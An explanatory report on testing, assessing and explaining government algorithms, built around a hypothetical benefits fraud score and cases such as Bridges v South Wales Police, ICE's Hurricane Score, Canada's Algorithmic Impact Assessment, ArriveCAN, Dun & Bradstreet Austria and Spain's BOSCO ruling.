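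The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. The agency then reversed such findings unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown of wages, which employers were often reluctant to do. Some of these reversals therefore show only that the agency could not prove fraud, not that the claimant was honest. Even so, comparing the averages with weekly payroll records for a few dozen people would have exposed the problem before anyone received a penalty. A human check could easily repeat the mistake, since these were the cases in which staff had been involved.

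### Testing a system from outside

Michigan's mistake was in a rule that anyone with access to the system could have read. An agency that buys a fraud score may not be able to see the source code, the model or the data. In that case, the Office of Management and Budget requires the agency to test the system another way, such as by querying the service and observing the outputs, or by giving the vendor test data and obtaining the results.

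The agency can learn a good deal by querying the system, without seeing its code. It can submit old claims whose outcomes it knows and fill in the table of hits and mistakes. It can also submit the same claim twice with one detail changed, such as the claimant's sex or whether the employer is seasonal, and see whether the score changes.

But testers will find only the problems that their test claims trigger. If the score is wrong for people with two employers and a foreign bank account, and no test claim has both, the results will look fine. The paired claims can also be falsely reassuring, because changing the claimant's sex may make no difference if the model has picked up much the same information from occupation and working hours. Testers see the scores but not the reasons for them, so they have little basis for predicting how the system will treat a kind of claim they haven't tried.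 Methods for explaining models can offer clues, though they also have weaknesses.

A test that the vendor runs on the agency's data is weaker evidence, because the agency has to trust that the vendor ran the version it sells, ran it only once and reported everything. The agency should withhold the outcomes and score the results itself. It should also not reuse the file to test later versions, since the vendor has seen the claims and could tune the next version to them. Contract terms can secure better access than either method gives.

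### Face recognition in South Wales

South Wales Police faced this problem with AFR Locate, which compared the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist. The force had licensed the software, NeoFace Watch, from a subsidiary of the Japanese company NEC. Edward Bridges challenged the use of AFR Locate in Cardiff, and the case reached the Court of Appeal (*R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors*, 2020). One ground was the public sector equality duty, which requires British public authorities to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. *Proving algorithmic discrimination* (Maxwell and Tomlinson, 2020) describes the underlying dilemma as how courts should divide the burden of testing for and proving discrimination between the government and the person affected.

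The force did have some figures from one of its officers, who had reviewed 290 alerts from deployments in 2017 and 2018. Of these, 82 were correct and 208 were false. Of the alerts for men, 66% were false, compared with 82% of those for women. The officer noted that a number of the false alerts for women mainly involved two people with very generic features. About 98% of both the correct and the false alerts concerned people the officer classed as "white north European". The officer concluded that there was no sign of bias.

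The Court of Appeal rejected this because the officer had data only on people who triggered an alert, and nobody knew how many women or people from ethnic minorities had walked past the cameras without triggering one. The arithmetic supports the court, because the same alerts are compatible with bias against men, bias against women, or no bias. There were 124 false alerts for men and 84 for women. If women made up half of the people scanned, a man was about 1.5 times as likely as a woman to be wrongly picked out. If women made up 30%, a woman was about 1.6 times as likely as a man to be wrongly picked out. The percentages for ethnicity imply only about three false alerts in total for people who were not "white north European", which is far too few to support any conclusion.

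The numbers were missing for a good reason, since the system protected people's privacy by deleting their data almost immediately if they did not match the watchlist. A force in this position could still recruit volunteers of known sex and ethnicity, put their pictures on a test watchlist and have them walk past the camera.

An NEC manager stated, with little supporting evidence, that the training data contained roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities, but said that their exact make-up was commercially sensitive. Anil Jain, a computer scientist who gave evidence for Bridges, replied that the force could not assess whether the software was biased without the demographic details of the training data. This is slightly overstated, because a trial with volunteers could measure differences in error rates without any training data, although it could not explain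 them. Even if the force had been able to verify the manager's statement, it would not have settled whether the software was biased, because a balanced training set does not guarantee equal error rates.

The Court of Appeal held that the force had failed in its duty because it had never tried to satisfy itself, directly or through independent verification, that the software had no unacceptable bias. The court did not decide whether the software was biased. The vendor's wish for confidentiality might be understandable, but the force could not delegate its duty. Requiring two people, including at least one police officer, to agree before anyone acted on a match was not enough either. The court also rejected the idea that a trial of the software deserves more leniency, and thought that gathering this information could matter even more before or during one. A British signatory who relies on a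 vendor's assurance about racial or sex bias should therefore expect to lose the argument in court.

### The Hurricane Score

A system can pass a statistical test and still give bad advice if its own use affects what it is trying to predict. From February 2019, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) used an algorithm called the Hurricane Score on people it supervises in the community, rather than detains, while their immigration cases are pending. According to *Hurricane Score*, an inventory entry published by ICE's parent department, the Department of Homeland Security, the model had learned from closed cases and scored each person from 1 to 5, with a higher score meaning a higher estimated risk of absconding. Officers could consider the score when deciding whether to tighten or relax supervision.

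*Biden administration surveillance and AI tools for tracking and ranking immigrants* (Parvini, Burke and Bedayn, 2024) describes a letter in which the department named some of the inputs, including the number of violations, the length of time in the programme and whether the person had a travel document. *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance* (Mackler, 2026) adds the level of monitoring the person had already received. People under closer supervision were therefore more likely to get a high score, which could justify even closer supervision.

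The usual test could easily miss this. Testers would take closed cases, hide the outcomes and check whether the score predicted who absconded. But closely watched people have more chances to be caught missing an appointment, so the model may partly learn whom officers chose to watch. If close supervision does stop people from absconding, the records could instead make risky people look safe. Either way, the test shows how people behaved under the supervision they had, but the officer needs to know how they would behave under a different level.

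A simple check would be to recalculate the scores as if everyone had received the same supervision and count how many change. A stronger check would be to relax supervision for a random selection of borderline cases and see whether they disappear more often than the other borderline cases. Randomly relaxing supervision would be much easier to defend than randomly tightening it.

In its entry, DHS answers "Yes" to the questions about testing before deployment and an impact assessment, and attributes the independent review to the Chief AI Officer, but gives no error rates. A signatory with only this information would know that somebody had tested the score but not whether it had performed well. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that ICE has since retired the score and mentions no official reason.

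The fraud score could create a similar loop. If investigators open only the claims it flags, next year's training data will contain only frauds of the kind it already detects. The random sample of unflagged claims would have to continue for as long as the agency uses the score.

### Why certificates expire

A test result applies to one version of a system, used on one population at one time. The manager who gave evidence in the Bridges case said that NEC typically released a new version of its algorithm every year. Even if South Wales Police had tested its software thoroughly, the force could have learned little for certain from the result about the next year's version.

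The result can also go out of date even if the software doesn't change. Suppose publicity about the fraud score scares off half of the fraudsters, so that 1% of claims are fraudulent instead of 2%. The score still catches 80% of fraudulent claims and flags 5% of honest ones. It now flags 5,750 claims, of which 800 are fraudulent, so the share of flags that are correct falls from 25% to 14%. The Office of Management and Budget requires monitoring that can detect changes in the data, the context of use and the system itself.

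General-purpose language models make this harder. Suppose the agency adds one to summarise claimants' files for caseworkers. A summary can go wrong in many ways, such as leaving out a doctor's letter, confusing two employers or inventing a date, so people have to read the summaries and agree on what counts as an error. The model may also summarise the same file differently each time. Testers should therefore run each file several times, but repeated runs of one file are not independent trials.

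The summaries depend on the model, the agency's written instructions, and any documents the model can search. A certificate needs to specify the exact version of each. The vendor may replace the model behind an online service without changing the product's name, and the new version may be worse at reading this agency's files even if it is better in general. An agency often cannot tell whether such an update is a "significant modification" until it has tested the new version.

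Frequent updates therefore make testing expensive. If the vendor updates the model every month, and the agency wants to support a claim that the error rate is below 1% in each of four groups, the agency needs at least 1,200 newly marked files a month, or 14,400 a year. An agency that cannot afford this could ask the vendor to keep the tested version running unchanged for a fixed period, and have the certificate expire when that period ends.

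## What do privacy, security and ethical assessments add?

Performance tests show only how often the fraud score is right. Governments use separate privacy, security and ethical assessments to examine whether the agency may use claimants' records, whether outsiders could steal them, and whether scoring is an acceptable way to treat people who depend on benefits. Often a different official is responsible for each assessment.

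| Assessment | Question | Method | Who signs or answers for it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US privacy impact assessment | How does the agency collect, store, share and protect personal information? | Written analysis before the agency builds or buys the system | The chief information officer or an equivalent official reviews it | A document that the agency publishes where practicable |
| EU and UK data protection impact assessment | Is this use of personal data necessary and proportionate, and what could it do to people? | Written analysis of the data use, its risks and the safeguards | The organisation using the data; the law requires no individual signature | Go ahead, change the plan or consult the regulator |
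| US authorisation to operate | Is the remaining security and privacy risk to the system acceptable? | Staff select, test and document controls | A senior "authorising official" | Permission, sometimes with conditions, or refusal |
| Canadian Algorithmic Impact Assessment | How seriously could the system affect people? | 106 questions, most of them with points | The assistant deputy minister | A level from I to IV, which determines further duties |
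| Dutch human rights assessment | Should the government use this algorithm, given its effect on people's rights? | Group discussion and written reasons | The responsible official or politician | Advice, conditions and a decision on the remaining risk |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Whom could this high-risk system harm, and how? | Written answers under six headings | The organisation using the system; the law requires no individual signature | An assessment whose results go to a supervisory authority |

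### Personal data

Under section 208 of the E-Government Act of 2002, a US federal agency must complete a privacy impact assessment before it develops or buys a system that handles information about identifiable people. For the fraud score, staff would write down which records the model uses, why the agency needs them, who else receives them and how the agency protects them. The hardest part is reuse, because claimants gave the agency their bank details to get paid and the agency would now use them to estimate whether claimants are cheating.

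The EU's General Data Protection Regulation and its British counterpart go further. When a use of personal data is likely to create a high risk for people, the organisation must assess that risk and whether the use is necessary and proportionate. Performance tests help show whether it is necessary. If the fraud score finds 80% of frauds with claimants' bank records and 78% without them, the agency will struggle to justify using the records.

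If a high risk remains despite the safeguards, the agency must consult the data protection regulator before it starts. A regulator that thinks the plan would break the law normally has eight weeks to give written advice, or fourteen in complex cases, and it can forbid the use. US federal agencies have no equivalent regulator to consult. But a European agency judges for itself whether a high risk remains, so it does not have to consult the regulator if it considers its safeguards good enough.

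American privacy officers also have incomplete guidance on AI. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, brought together 12 experts. They identified 10 privacy risks and 13 challenges in managing them. GAO thought that guidance from the Office of Management and Budget could reasonably address 10 of the challenges. It found that existing guidance fully addressed two of these, staff skills and scaling up AI with privacy protections, and partly addressed the other eight.

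One gap is that the guidance does not explain how to adapt the privacy impact assessment to AI. A privacy officer could complete the usual form for the fraud score by listing the records that go in, without considering what the model infers from them. But the model combines address changes, wages and bank details into a new and damaging piece of information about the claimant. The experts named this kind of inference as a risk, but memorandum M-25-21 tells agencies to assess effects on privacy without specifying which ones.

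GAO recommended that the Office of Management and Budget give examples of known risks and either issue guidance on the unresolved challenges or help agencies share information about them. The Office did not comment. GAO rated the guidance, not how well agencies protect data, so an agency with good privacy staff may be doing much better. In 2022, however, privacy officials at 20 of 24 large agencies told GAO they had difficulty applying privacy requirements to new technologies, and 13 of the 20 attributed this to a lack of guidance or expertise.

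Protecting privacy can also make a system harder to test, as South Wales Police's deletion of unmatched faces showed. GAO's experts noted that a model is difficult to evaluate without the sensitive information that the evaluation might expose. If the privacy office wants the fraud score's records deleted after a month and the statisticians need them for a year, someone senior to both has to decide how long to keep them.

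### Security and the authorisation to operate

An authorisation to operate is a senior official's permission to run a federal information system. Staff first rate how much harm would follow if someone stole the system's information, altered it or made it unavailable. The highest of these three ratings determines the minimum set of controls. Staff then adapt that set using a catalogue of controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which includes access limits, encryption and activity logs. Once the controls are in place, an assessor tests whether they work.

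The authorising official receives the security plan, the test results and a list of weaknesses the agency has not yet fixed, with dates for fixing them. The official can refuse permission, or grant it and accept the remaining risk. An authorised system may therefore have known flaws that the official has judged acceptable for now.

In M-25-21, the Office of Management and Budget states that the process for accepting AI risk "is separate from, and does not supersede" this authorisation, so the fraud score needs both. The memorandum's definition of AI risk excludes the privacy, security and confidentiality of the data used to train a model or fed into it, but includes deliberate attempts to fool the model. The authorising official should consider the risk that a thief copies claimants' bank details. Fraudsters might also discover that claims under $400 never trigger a flag, and keep their claims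 below that amount. That weakness belongs in the AI impact assessment, which the fraud manager signs.

M-25-21 directs agencies to cite the privacy assessment in the AI impact assessment where relevant. It does not list the security authorisation among the impact assessment's required contents, so the fraud manager may never see the security file.

Some dangers are easy for both offices to miss. The Office of Management and Budget warns that a model can reveal sensitive details of the data used to develop it, and that agencies should not assume the model and the data pose the same risks. Suppose the vendor retrains its model on the agency's claims and keeps the new version when the contract ends. Some of the claimants' information would leave inside the model, but the privacy office may have checked only the records, and the security office only the agency's own computers.

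### Canada's points

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment rates the possible effect on people by adding up points. According to the Government of Canada, the current questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, which give a raw impact score of up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, which give a mitigation score of up to 77. If the mitigation score reaches 80% of its maximum, the tool deducts 15% from the raw score. The resulting score, as a percentage of 169, determines the level. Up to 25% is level I, 26% to 50% is level II, 51% to 75% is level III, and anything higher is level IV.

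Suppose the benefits agency is Canadian and the answers about its fraud score earn the following points. The answers and points are invented, but the maximums are real.

| Risk area | Answer | Points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Many claimants have disabilities, and fraudsters have a reason to exploit the system | 14 | 22 |
| System | A vendor built the model and the agency configures it | 10 | 17 |
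| Algorithm | The model learned from past cases and gives no reasons for a score | 10 | 15 |
| Decision | Which benefit claims to investigate | 2 | 8 |
| Impact | A wrong flag can delay someone's income for weeks | 28 | 52 |
| Data | Personal records from several sources | 30 | 55 |
| Raw impact score | | 94 | 169 |

The agency also earns 60 of the 77 points for safeguards. That is 78%, just short of the threshold for a deduction, so the score stays at 94. This is 56% of the maximum, which is level III.

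Now suppose the agency earns two more points for safeguards, perhaps by finishing its privacy impact assessment, which counts towards the mitigation score. That score is now 62 points, or 81%, so the tool deducts 15% from the raw score. This leaves 79.9 points, or 47%, and the system drops to level II. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a human must make the final decision at the two highest levels, so this requirement no longer applies, even though the model makes the same mistakes as before.

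The threshold is a crude way to reward safeguards, though rewarding them is reasonable. An agency with 61 points gets no deduction, the same as an agency with none. An agency with 62 gets the full deduction and can leave out any 15 points' worth of safeguards. Good consultation can therefore make up for poor data checks in the score, but it doesn't help a claimant whose wages are wrong in the file.

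The treatment of unknown answers is harder to defend. Under the instructions, officials who do not know an answer must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, but for questions about risk it means that missing information lowers the risk score. If the vendor refuses to describe its training data and the agency therefore records ten fewer risk points, the raw score falls from 94 to 84, or 49.7% of the maximum. The fraud score then drops to level II without any deduction for safeguards.

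The level can also depend on the year of the assessment. An earlier version of the tool had 51 risk questions and 34 on mitigation, and World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* describes repeated changes to the criteria and scoring. The same system might have received a different level a few years ago, so old and new scores are not reliably comparable.

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gives the impact score of a real system that resembles the fraud score in some ways. The system helps to decide which employment insurance claims officers should recalculate. It scored 30 points, which put it at level I, where no outside expert had to check the impact score. Staff make random spot checks of claims where they expect no change in benefits, which is a sensible way to find people the system has missed.

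Even so, scoring by points has an advantage over written assessments. Each level brings fixed duties, so a department that reaches level III cannot use a written argument to exempt itself from further checks.

### Written reasons in the Netherlands and the EU

The Dutch government's assessment is based on group discussion rather than a points score. *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (Gerards, Muis and colleagues, 2026) recommends a group of four to seven people, which must include a project leader, a data scientist and a lawyer. The group discusses why the organisation wants the algorithm, what data and methods it uses, how staff will use the results, and which rights it affects. It then advises whether to use the algorithm and under what conditions. The responsible official or politician can be asked to approve this advice and must decide whether to accept any remaining risks.

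The group has to give reasons for its answers. For example, it has to explain when the algorithm is good enough, what happens to people when it makes mistakes, and how the organisation would stop using it. In the benefits agency, a Canadian official might record that a suspended payment is reversible, while a Dutch group would have to explain whether it is reversible for someone who misses the rent and loses their flat.

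The Dutch assessment also covers simple rules that involve no AI. The February 2026 version marks the questions that correspond to Article 27 of the EU's AI Act. According to a letter published by the Eerste Kamer (2025), the upper house of the Dutch parliament, the interior ministry recommends the assessment and is exploring how to make such an assessment more binding for certain algorithms.

Article 27, which the EU has postponed along with the other duties for high-risk systems, applies to public bodies and to private organisations that provide public services. Blijden, Smeets and van der Reijt (2026) list what the organisation must set out before it starts using a high-risk system:

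- the process in which it will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- the groups of people whom this is likely to affect
- the specific harms they could suffer
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what it will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain

A data protection assessment partly overlaps with an Article 27 assessment, but Blijden and colleagues point out that it concentrates on data protection, while an Article 27 assessment also covers harm from other causes. For example, if investigators using the fraud score visit one neighbourhood far more often than others, its residents may be harmed even though the agency handles everyone's data lawfully.

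Article 27 sets no score above which a higher official must approve a system. The organisation must send its results to a market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, but need not wait for permission. An organisation can therefore satisfy the article by fully and honestly describing serious risks, although other parts of the law may still forbid the use.

### When every part passes

In summer 2022, about 10,200 fully vaccinated travellers to Canada received messages telling them to quarantine when they did not have to. The messages came from ArriveCAN, the app the government used to collect travellers' health information during the pandemic, and warned of fines of up to $5,000. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Erroneous quarantine notifications from ArriveCAN* (2023) explains how this happened even though border officers were supposed to check such cases.

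Version 3.0 of the app had a fault that affected people with Apple devices who saved a form and returned to it later. The app failed to calculate whether they were exempt from quarantine and kept the default answer, that they were not. Border officers viewed each traveller's file in a different program, which made its own calculation and correctly showed the exemption. The officers therefore changed nothing, and because the app corrected its record only when an officer made a change, the wrong instruction stayed in force.

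In October 2021, the Public Health Agency of Canada completed an assessment of the app's automatic scanning of vaccination certificates (Government of Canada, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, 2021). The assessors reasoned that if the app could not read a certificate, an officer would inspect it and the harm would be brief and reversible. This reasoning helped to put the app at level II. The assessors had considered scanning errors that an officer would correct, but in 2022 the app sent out the wrong message even though the officers were right.

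The border agency had run more than 1,800 tests on the new version and more than 2,700 to check that older functions still worked. The Privacy Commissioner accepted that no agency can find every fault before release, but did not think it was unusual to save a form and return to it. The agency had also known that wrong quarantine messages were possible, because its contact page had offered a form for reporting them since April.

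The ArriveCAN case shows why checking one part of a system may reveal little about the whole. The app may not have had every approval it needed. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, a witness said the only available impact assessment dated from a year and a half after the app's launch.

The fraud score could go wrong in the same way even with every approval in place. The privacy office confirms that the agency may use the records, and the authorising official confirms that they are secure. The fraud manager accepts that 4,900 of the 6,500 flags will fall on honest people, because a caseworker will review each flag before anyone stops a payment. However, an old rule in the payment system suspends any claim with a query that has been open for 14 days. If caseworkers can clear only 4,000 flags in that time, the system suspends the other 2,500 claims. About 1,900 of these would belong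 to honest people if the error rate were the same across all flags, but the number is probably higher because caseworkers start with the highest scores.

Nobody decided to stop those payments, and each of the three officials can truthfully say that their own part worked. The fraud manager might also consider the payment rule someone else's responsibility, because M-25-21 covers functions that rely on AI, not the whole information system that contains them.

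Asking one of the Dutch questions could have exposed the problem. Gerards and colleagues ask whether the algorithm might have side effects on other algorithms or on the organisation's processes. They also tell teams that combine several algorithms to discuss the whole system's purpose, use and effect on rights, even if they examine each algorithm's technical details separately. The question helps only if someone taking part knows about the 14-day rule, so it makes sense to invite someone from the payments office.

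A practical test would be more reliable. The agency could put a few dummy claims through the whole process, leave the flags untouched and check what letters and payments go out on day 15. The Privacy Commissioner's report also contains a design rule that would have prevented both failures: an identifiable person should have to take a recorded, positive action before the system does anything that harms someone, so if nobody reviews a flag, the claimant should keep the money.

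### Can an agency assess its own system?

Agencies complete nearly all of these assessments themselves, for good reasons. The people who run the programme know what caseworkers do when they are busy and which old payment rules still apply. They can also start early, when it is still easy to drop a data source or choose a simpler model. The meetings that Gerards and colleagues suggest take about five hours in total, plus the lawyer's research, whereas an outside assessor might need weeks just to learn how the benefit works.

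Experience with the first version of the Dutch assessment supports part of this case. *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) reports on 15 pilots in Dutch public organisations. Participants who had doubted the assessment's value were pleasantly surprised, and said that discussions between lawyers, technical staff and managers had given them new insights. They also found the process slow at times and often did not know when an answer was good enough. Some worried that it would become a box-ticking exercise. The organisations had volunteered, and the organisers had trouble finding enough of them, so less willing organisations might benefit less.

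Blijden and colleagues examined the written answers in ten completed Dutch assessments, each with 57 questions. In four, the organisations had answered most questions fully and given reasons. In the other six, many answers were incomplete or did not address the question, and often consisted of just a few keywords. Blijden and colleagues judged only whether the answers fitted the questions and agreed with one another. They could not tell from the documents alone whether the answers were true, so even the four good assessments may contain errors.

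The sample probably makes the Dutch government look better than it is. The ministry invited dozens of organisations to take part, and the ten assessments came from only five of them, presumably among the more confident. Still, Blijden and colleagues found that completing the form, even poorly, had often led to a useful conversation about ethics that the organisation would not otherwise have had. This is only mildly reassuring for a signatory, who cannot rely on a conversation that nobody wrote down.

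Blijden and colleagues also looked at six privacy assessments from the same organisations. All were reasonable to excellent, with reasons for nearly every answer. The difference may be because organisations have had much longer to practise privacy assessments and because the law requires them in some cases, but six documents are too few to be sure.

A further problem with self-assessment in Canada is that the people who answer the questions have an incentive to understate the impact, because a lower level means fewer duties for them. A project team with a launch date can easily persuade itself that a delayed payment is a "moderate" impact. This incentive does not prove that departments cheat. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) also makes the general point that how well impact assessments work depends on an institution's incentives and on how it carries them out.

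Departments must be ready to produce documents that support their answers, so an outsider could check a few answers without repeating the whole assessment. For the fraud score, a checker might ask for the vendor's description of the training data, the latest test results for seasonal workers and the written instructions to caseworkers. The checker might also find that one of these documents does not exist, which no score would have shown. Such random checks would be most useful at level I, where no peer reviewer compares the answers with the documents.

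## What explanation must a public algorithm be able to give?

An impact assessment explains a system to the officials who approve it. A claimant whose payments stop needs instead to know what they can dispute, and a caseworker needs to know when to distrust the system's score. A court or campaign group may want to check whether the software follows the law. Most legal duties to explain an algorithm cover only one of these audiences.

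| Rule | Who receives the explanation | When | If the agency cannot give it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | The person affected | Published in general terms at the lowest level; with the decision for graver systems | The Treasury Board can act against the department, but the decision stands unless a court overturns it |
| French administrative law | The person affected | A notice in the decision, details on request | The agency may not rely on the algorithm alone |
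| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 15 | The person affected | On request | A regulator or court can order the explanation |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The person affected | On request, after the decision | The person can complain to a market surveillance authority |
| US Constitution, due process | The person affected | Usually before the agency takes away a benefit or a job | A court can stop the agency from using the system |
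| EU AI Act, Article 13 | The agency using the system | Before use | The provider may not sell the system for that use |
| Spanish transparency law | Anyone who asks | On request | A court can order the agency to release the code |

### What Canada and France owe the person affected

People cannot ask about an algorithm if they don't know the agency used one. *Algorithms, AI systems and public services* (2024), by France's ombudsman, the Defender of Rights, reports relatively few complaints about algorithms and explains that people see the outcome of a decision but not the process behind it.

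Canada requires departments to disclose more as a system's impact level rises. Under the Treasury Board of Canada's 2023 text, a level I system needs no notice. At level II, the department must tell people in plain language, wherever they deal with it, that a system helps make the decision. At levels III and IV, it must also publish a description of the system.

The explanation requirements also increase with the scale. At the bottom, the department need only publish a general explanation of common results on a website. For systems higher on the scale, it must send an explanation with any decision that denies a benefit or service or involves a regulatory action, even if the client does not ask for one. The explanation covers the system's role, the data and criteria it used, its output, the main factors behind the decision and the ways to challenge it.

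If the fraud score were rated level III, a claimant who was refused a benefit would get this explanation. A claimant whom investigators only visited would not, because a visit is not a denial. It is less clear whether a suspension lasting weeks counts as a denial, and an agency that wanted to avoid explaining it could call it a delay.

Under a 2016 French law, an agency that uses an algorithm to make or help make a decision about an individual must mention the algorithm in the decision, even if an official makes the final decision. On request, the agency must also explain how far the algorithm contributed, which data it used and where they came from, which parameters it applied to the person's case and with what weights, and what operations it carried out. Since July 2020, a fully automated decision that does not mention the algorithm has been void.

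In 2018 the French parliament allowed agencies to make more decisions by algorithm alone. Opponents argued that a self-learning program could change its own rules, so that officials would no longer know which rules they had applied. France's constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel (2018), upheld the law in its decision 2018-765 DC, but read strict conditions into it:

- If the agency cannot disclose how the algorithm works without breaching a legally protected secret, it may not base a decision on the algorithm alone.
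- The person must be able to appeal within the administration, and the official who hears the appeal may not rely on the algorithm alone either.
- The algorithm may not use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.
- The agency must understand the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain, in detail and intelligibly, how it treated this person. An algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and validation therefore cannot be the sole basis of a decision.

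The last condition still allows machine learning. A benefits agency could probably retrain its fraud score once a year, test the new version and approve it, if it could still explain the results. But it could not let a score that adjusts itself every night to caseworkers' latest findings stop payments automatically.

These conditions apply only when the algorithm decides alone, so an agency can avoid them by having a person sign the decision, as a caseworker already does in our hypothetical agency. The Defender of Rights therefore questions how much the human contributes to decisions that agencies describe as "partially automated".

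### The European right to an explanation

The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Lawyers argued for years about whether this was a right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that it was.

A mobile phone company refused a customer, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet explained the assessment to her only vaguely, saying that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It also sent her information suggesting that her credit was very good, which appeared to contradict the assessment that led to the refusal.

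An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought CK should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data produced the same value. The expert also wanted the company to supply a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a year, so CK could check the answer.

The Court of Justice chose a simpler standard. The company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied", in a concise and intelligible form, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. This duty applies however complex the system is. Providing a complex formula does not meet the standard, and neither does describing every step. It could be enough to tell CK how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different.

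CK could understand an explanation of this kind but could hardly check whether it was true. The judgment only partly addresses this problem. A company that claims the information contains trade secrets or other people's data must give it to the data protection regulator or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Under the judgment, EU law does not allow a blanket exclusion like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

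The right also applies to public bodies, but only to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. This can include decisions that a person formally makes. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a law firm's note, explains that in an earlier case the Court of Justice treated a credit score as an automated decision in itself when a lender "draws strongly" on it. If the benefits agency's caseworkers stop payments on nearly every high score, the fraud score may count as the decision. If they examine each claim properly, the claimant may have no right to this particular explanation. To protect investigations, national law can also restrict the right, within limits.

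Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills this gap, because it doesn't require the decision to be fully automated. A person who is significantly affected by a decision based on a listed high-risk system, and who considers the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, can ask the agency for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The list includes systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for benefits or to withdraw them, so it probably covers the fraud score when caseworkers use it to stop payments. The article applies only where EU law doesn't already grant the same right. An agency might also meet the requirement to explain the system's role by saying that the score put the claim at the top of the queue, without explaining how the claim got that score.

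### Due process in the United States

No general federal rule in the United States gives people a comparable right. The 2024 memorandum M-24-10 came closest. It required agencies to notify people when AI contributed to an adverse decision about them, such as a denial of benefits, to give them a way to contact the agency and, where applicable, to explain the right to appeal. Agencies also had to honour any existing legal duty to explain the decision, but the memorandum did not create a new one. M-25-21, which replaced it, dropped the notice requirement. It states a preference for more explainable models and requires agencies to offer human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate.

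The firmer duties come from the Constitution. Government may not take away a person's property without due process of law, which usually means notice, reasons and a fair chance to reply. For this purpose, courts treat some public jobs and any benefit a person already receives as property.

*K.W. v. Armstrong* concerned adults with developmental disabilities in Idaho. The state used a formula to calculate their annual care budgets. When many of the budgets fell, the state did not explain the cuts and called the formula a trade secret. A federal court ordered the state to disclose it, and in 2015 an appeals court upheld an order blocking cuts that the state had not properly explained. Disclosure showed that the formula was based on very poor data, much of which the state had thrown out while building it. In 2016 the trial court held that the budget tool itself violated due process, and required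 better notices and regular testing.

The Houston school district used scores from a software company, SAS, to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results. Teachers with low scores could lose their jobs. SAS kept its equations and code secret, so teachers could not recalculate their scores. The district also would not correct individual mistakes promptly, because changing one teacher's score could change everyone else's.

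In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers' due process claim go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were right. The judge rejected a separate claim that the scores were too inaccurate to be a rational basis for decisions. American courts may tolerate an inaccurate score more readily than one that nobody can check. The case settled later that year without a final ruling, after the district agreed not to end contracts based on scores that teachers could not verify.

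The judge thought that SAS could keep its algorithm secret, but that if a public body makes decisions by a secret method that is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to stop using that method. The Conseil constitutionnel reached much the same conclusion by different reasoning. Under both rulings, the government may have to stop relying on an algorithm for decisions of this kind if the vendor keeps it secret.

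### What the caseworker needs to know

A caseworker cannot explain a score to a claimant without understanding it. Article 13 of the AI Act, whose duties the EU has postponed, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the organisation using them can interpret the output. Providers must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and human oversight measures, any features that help explain its output and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups.

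Accuracy figures for separate groups can matter a great deal to a caseworker. About 25% of the fraud score's flags are correct overall, but only about 10% are correct for seasonal workers (160 of 1,630), compared with about 30% for everyone else. A caseworker who knows this will look much harder for an innocent explanation when the score flags a seasonal worker. Without the group figures, a flag seems equally reliable for every claimant.

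Article 13 only gets the information to the agency, which still has to pass it on to its employees. Canada makes this step explicit by requiring the responsible official to train employees well enough "to review, explain and oversee" the system. Level II requires only documentation, level III requires employees to complete courses, and level IV requires them to repeat those courses. Canada's text does not require anyone to test whether a caseworker can explain an actual result, although an agency could easily do so with a few old claims.

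### Spain's BOSCO case

A campaign group can't use an explanation written for one claimant to find out whether a program is wrong about thousands of people. This problem arose in Spain, where a program called BOSCO determines who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. According to FSFE (2026), the European free-software foundation, a 2009 law introduced the discount for an estimated 5 million households. After the government tightened the conditions, every existing recipient had to reapply by the end of 2018.

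The household's energy supplier enters the applicant's details and must follow the green or red flag that BOSCO returns. BOSCO gives no reason when it finds that someone doesn't qualify. Civio, a foundation that monitors public institutions, reported in 2019 that the program was wrongly refusing eligible people. It told the court that the program had mistakenly refused some widows, and that large families had to give a form of consent that the rules did not require.

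Spain's transparency council had told the ministry to give Civio the technical specification and test results, but not the source code. Two courts agreed that the code could stay secret. Government experts had warned that attackers could study it for unknown flaws and then break into linked databases, which held information about disabilities and victims of gender violence.

Spain's Supreme Court overturned those rulings in September 2025 and ordered the government to give Civio the code. The Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025) accepts that copyright protects BOSCO but gives that protection little weight, because the state created the program itself for a public purpose and was not competing in a market. The government could reduce the risk of misuse by requiring Civio to sign a confidentiality agreement.

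The security argument failed because it would have kept all government code from the public, since releasing any program's code may make its flaws easier to exploit. The Supreme Court added that outside scrutiny can also reveal flaws early, and that the government had published the code of its own Covid tracing app.

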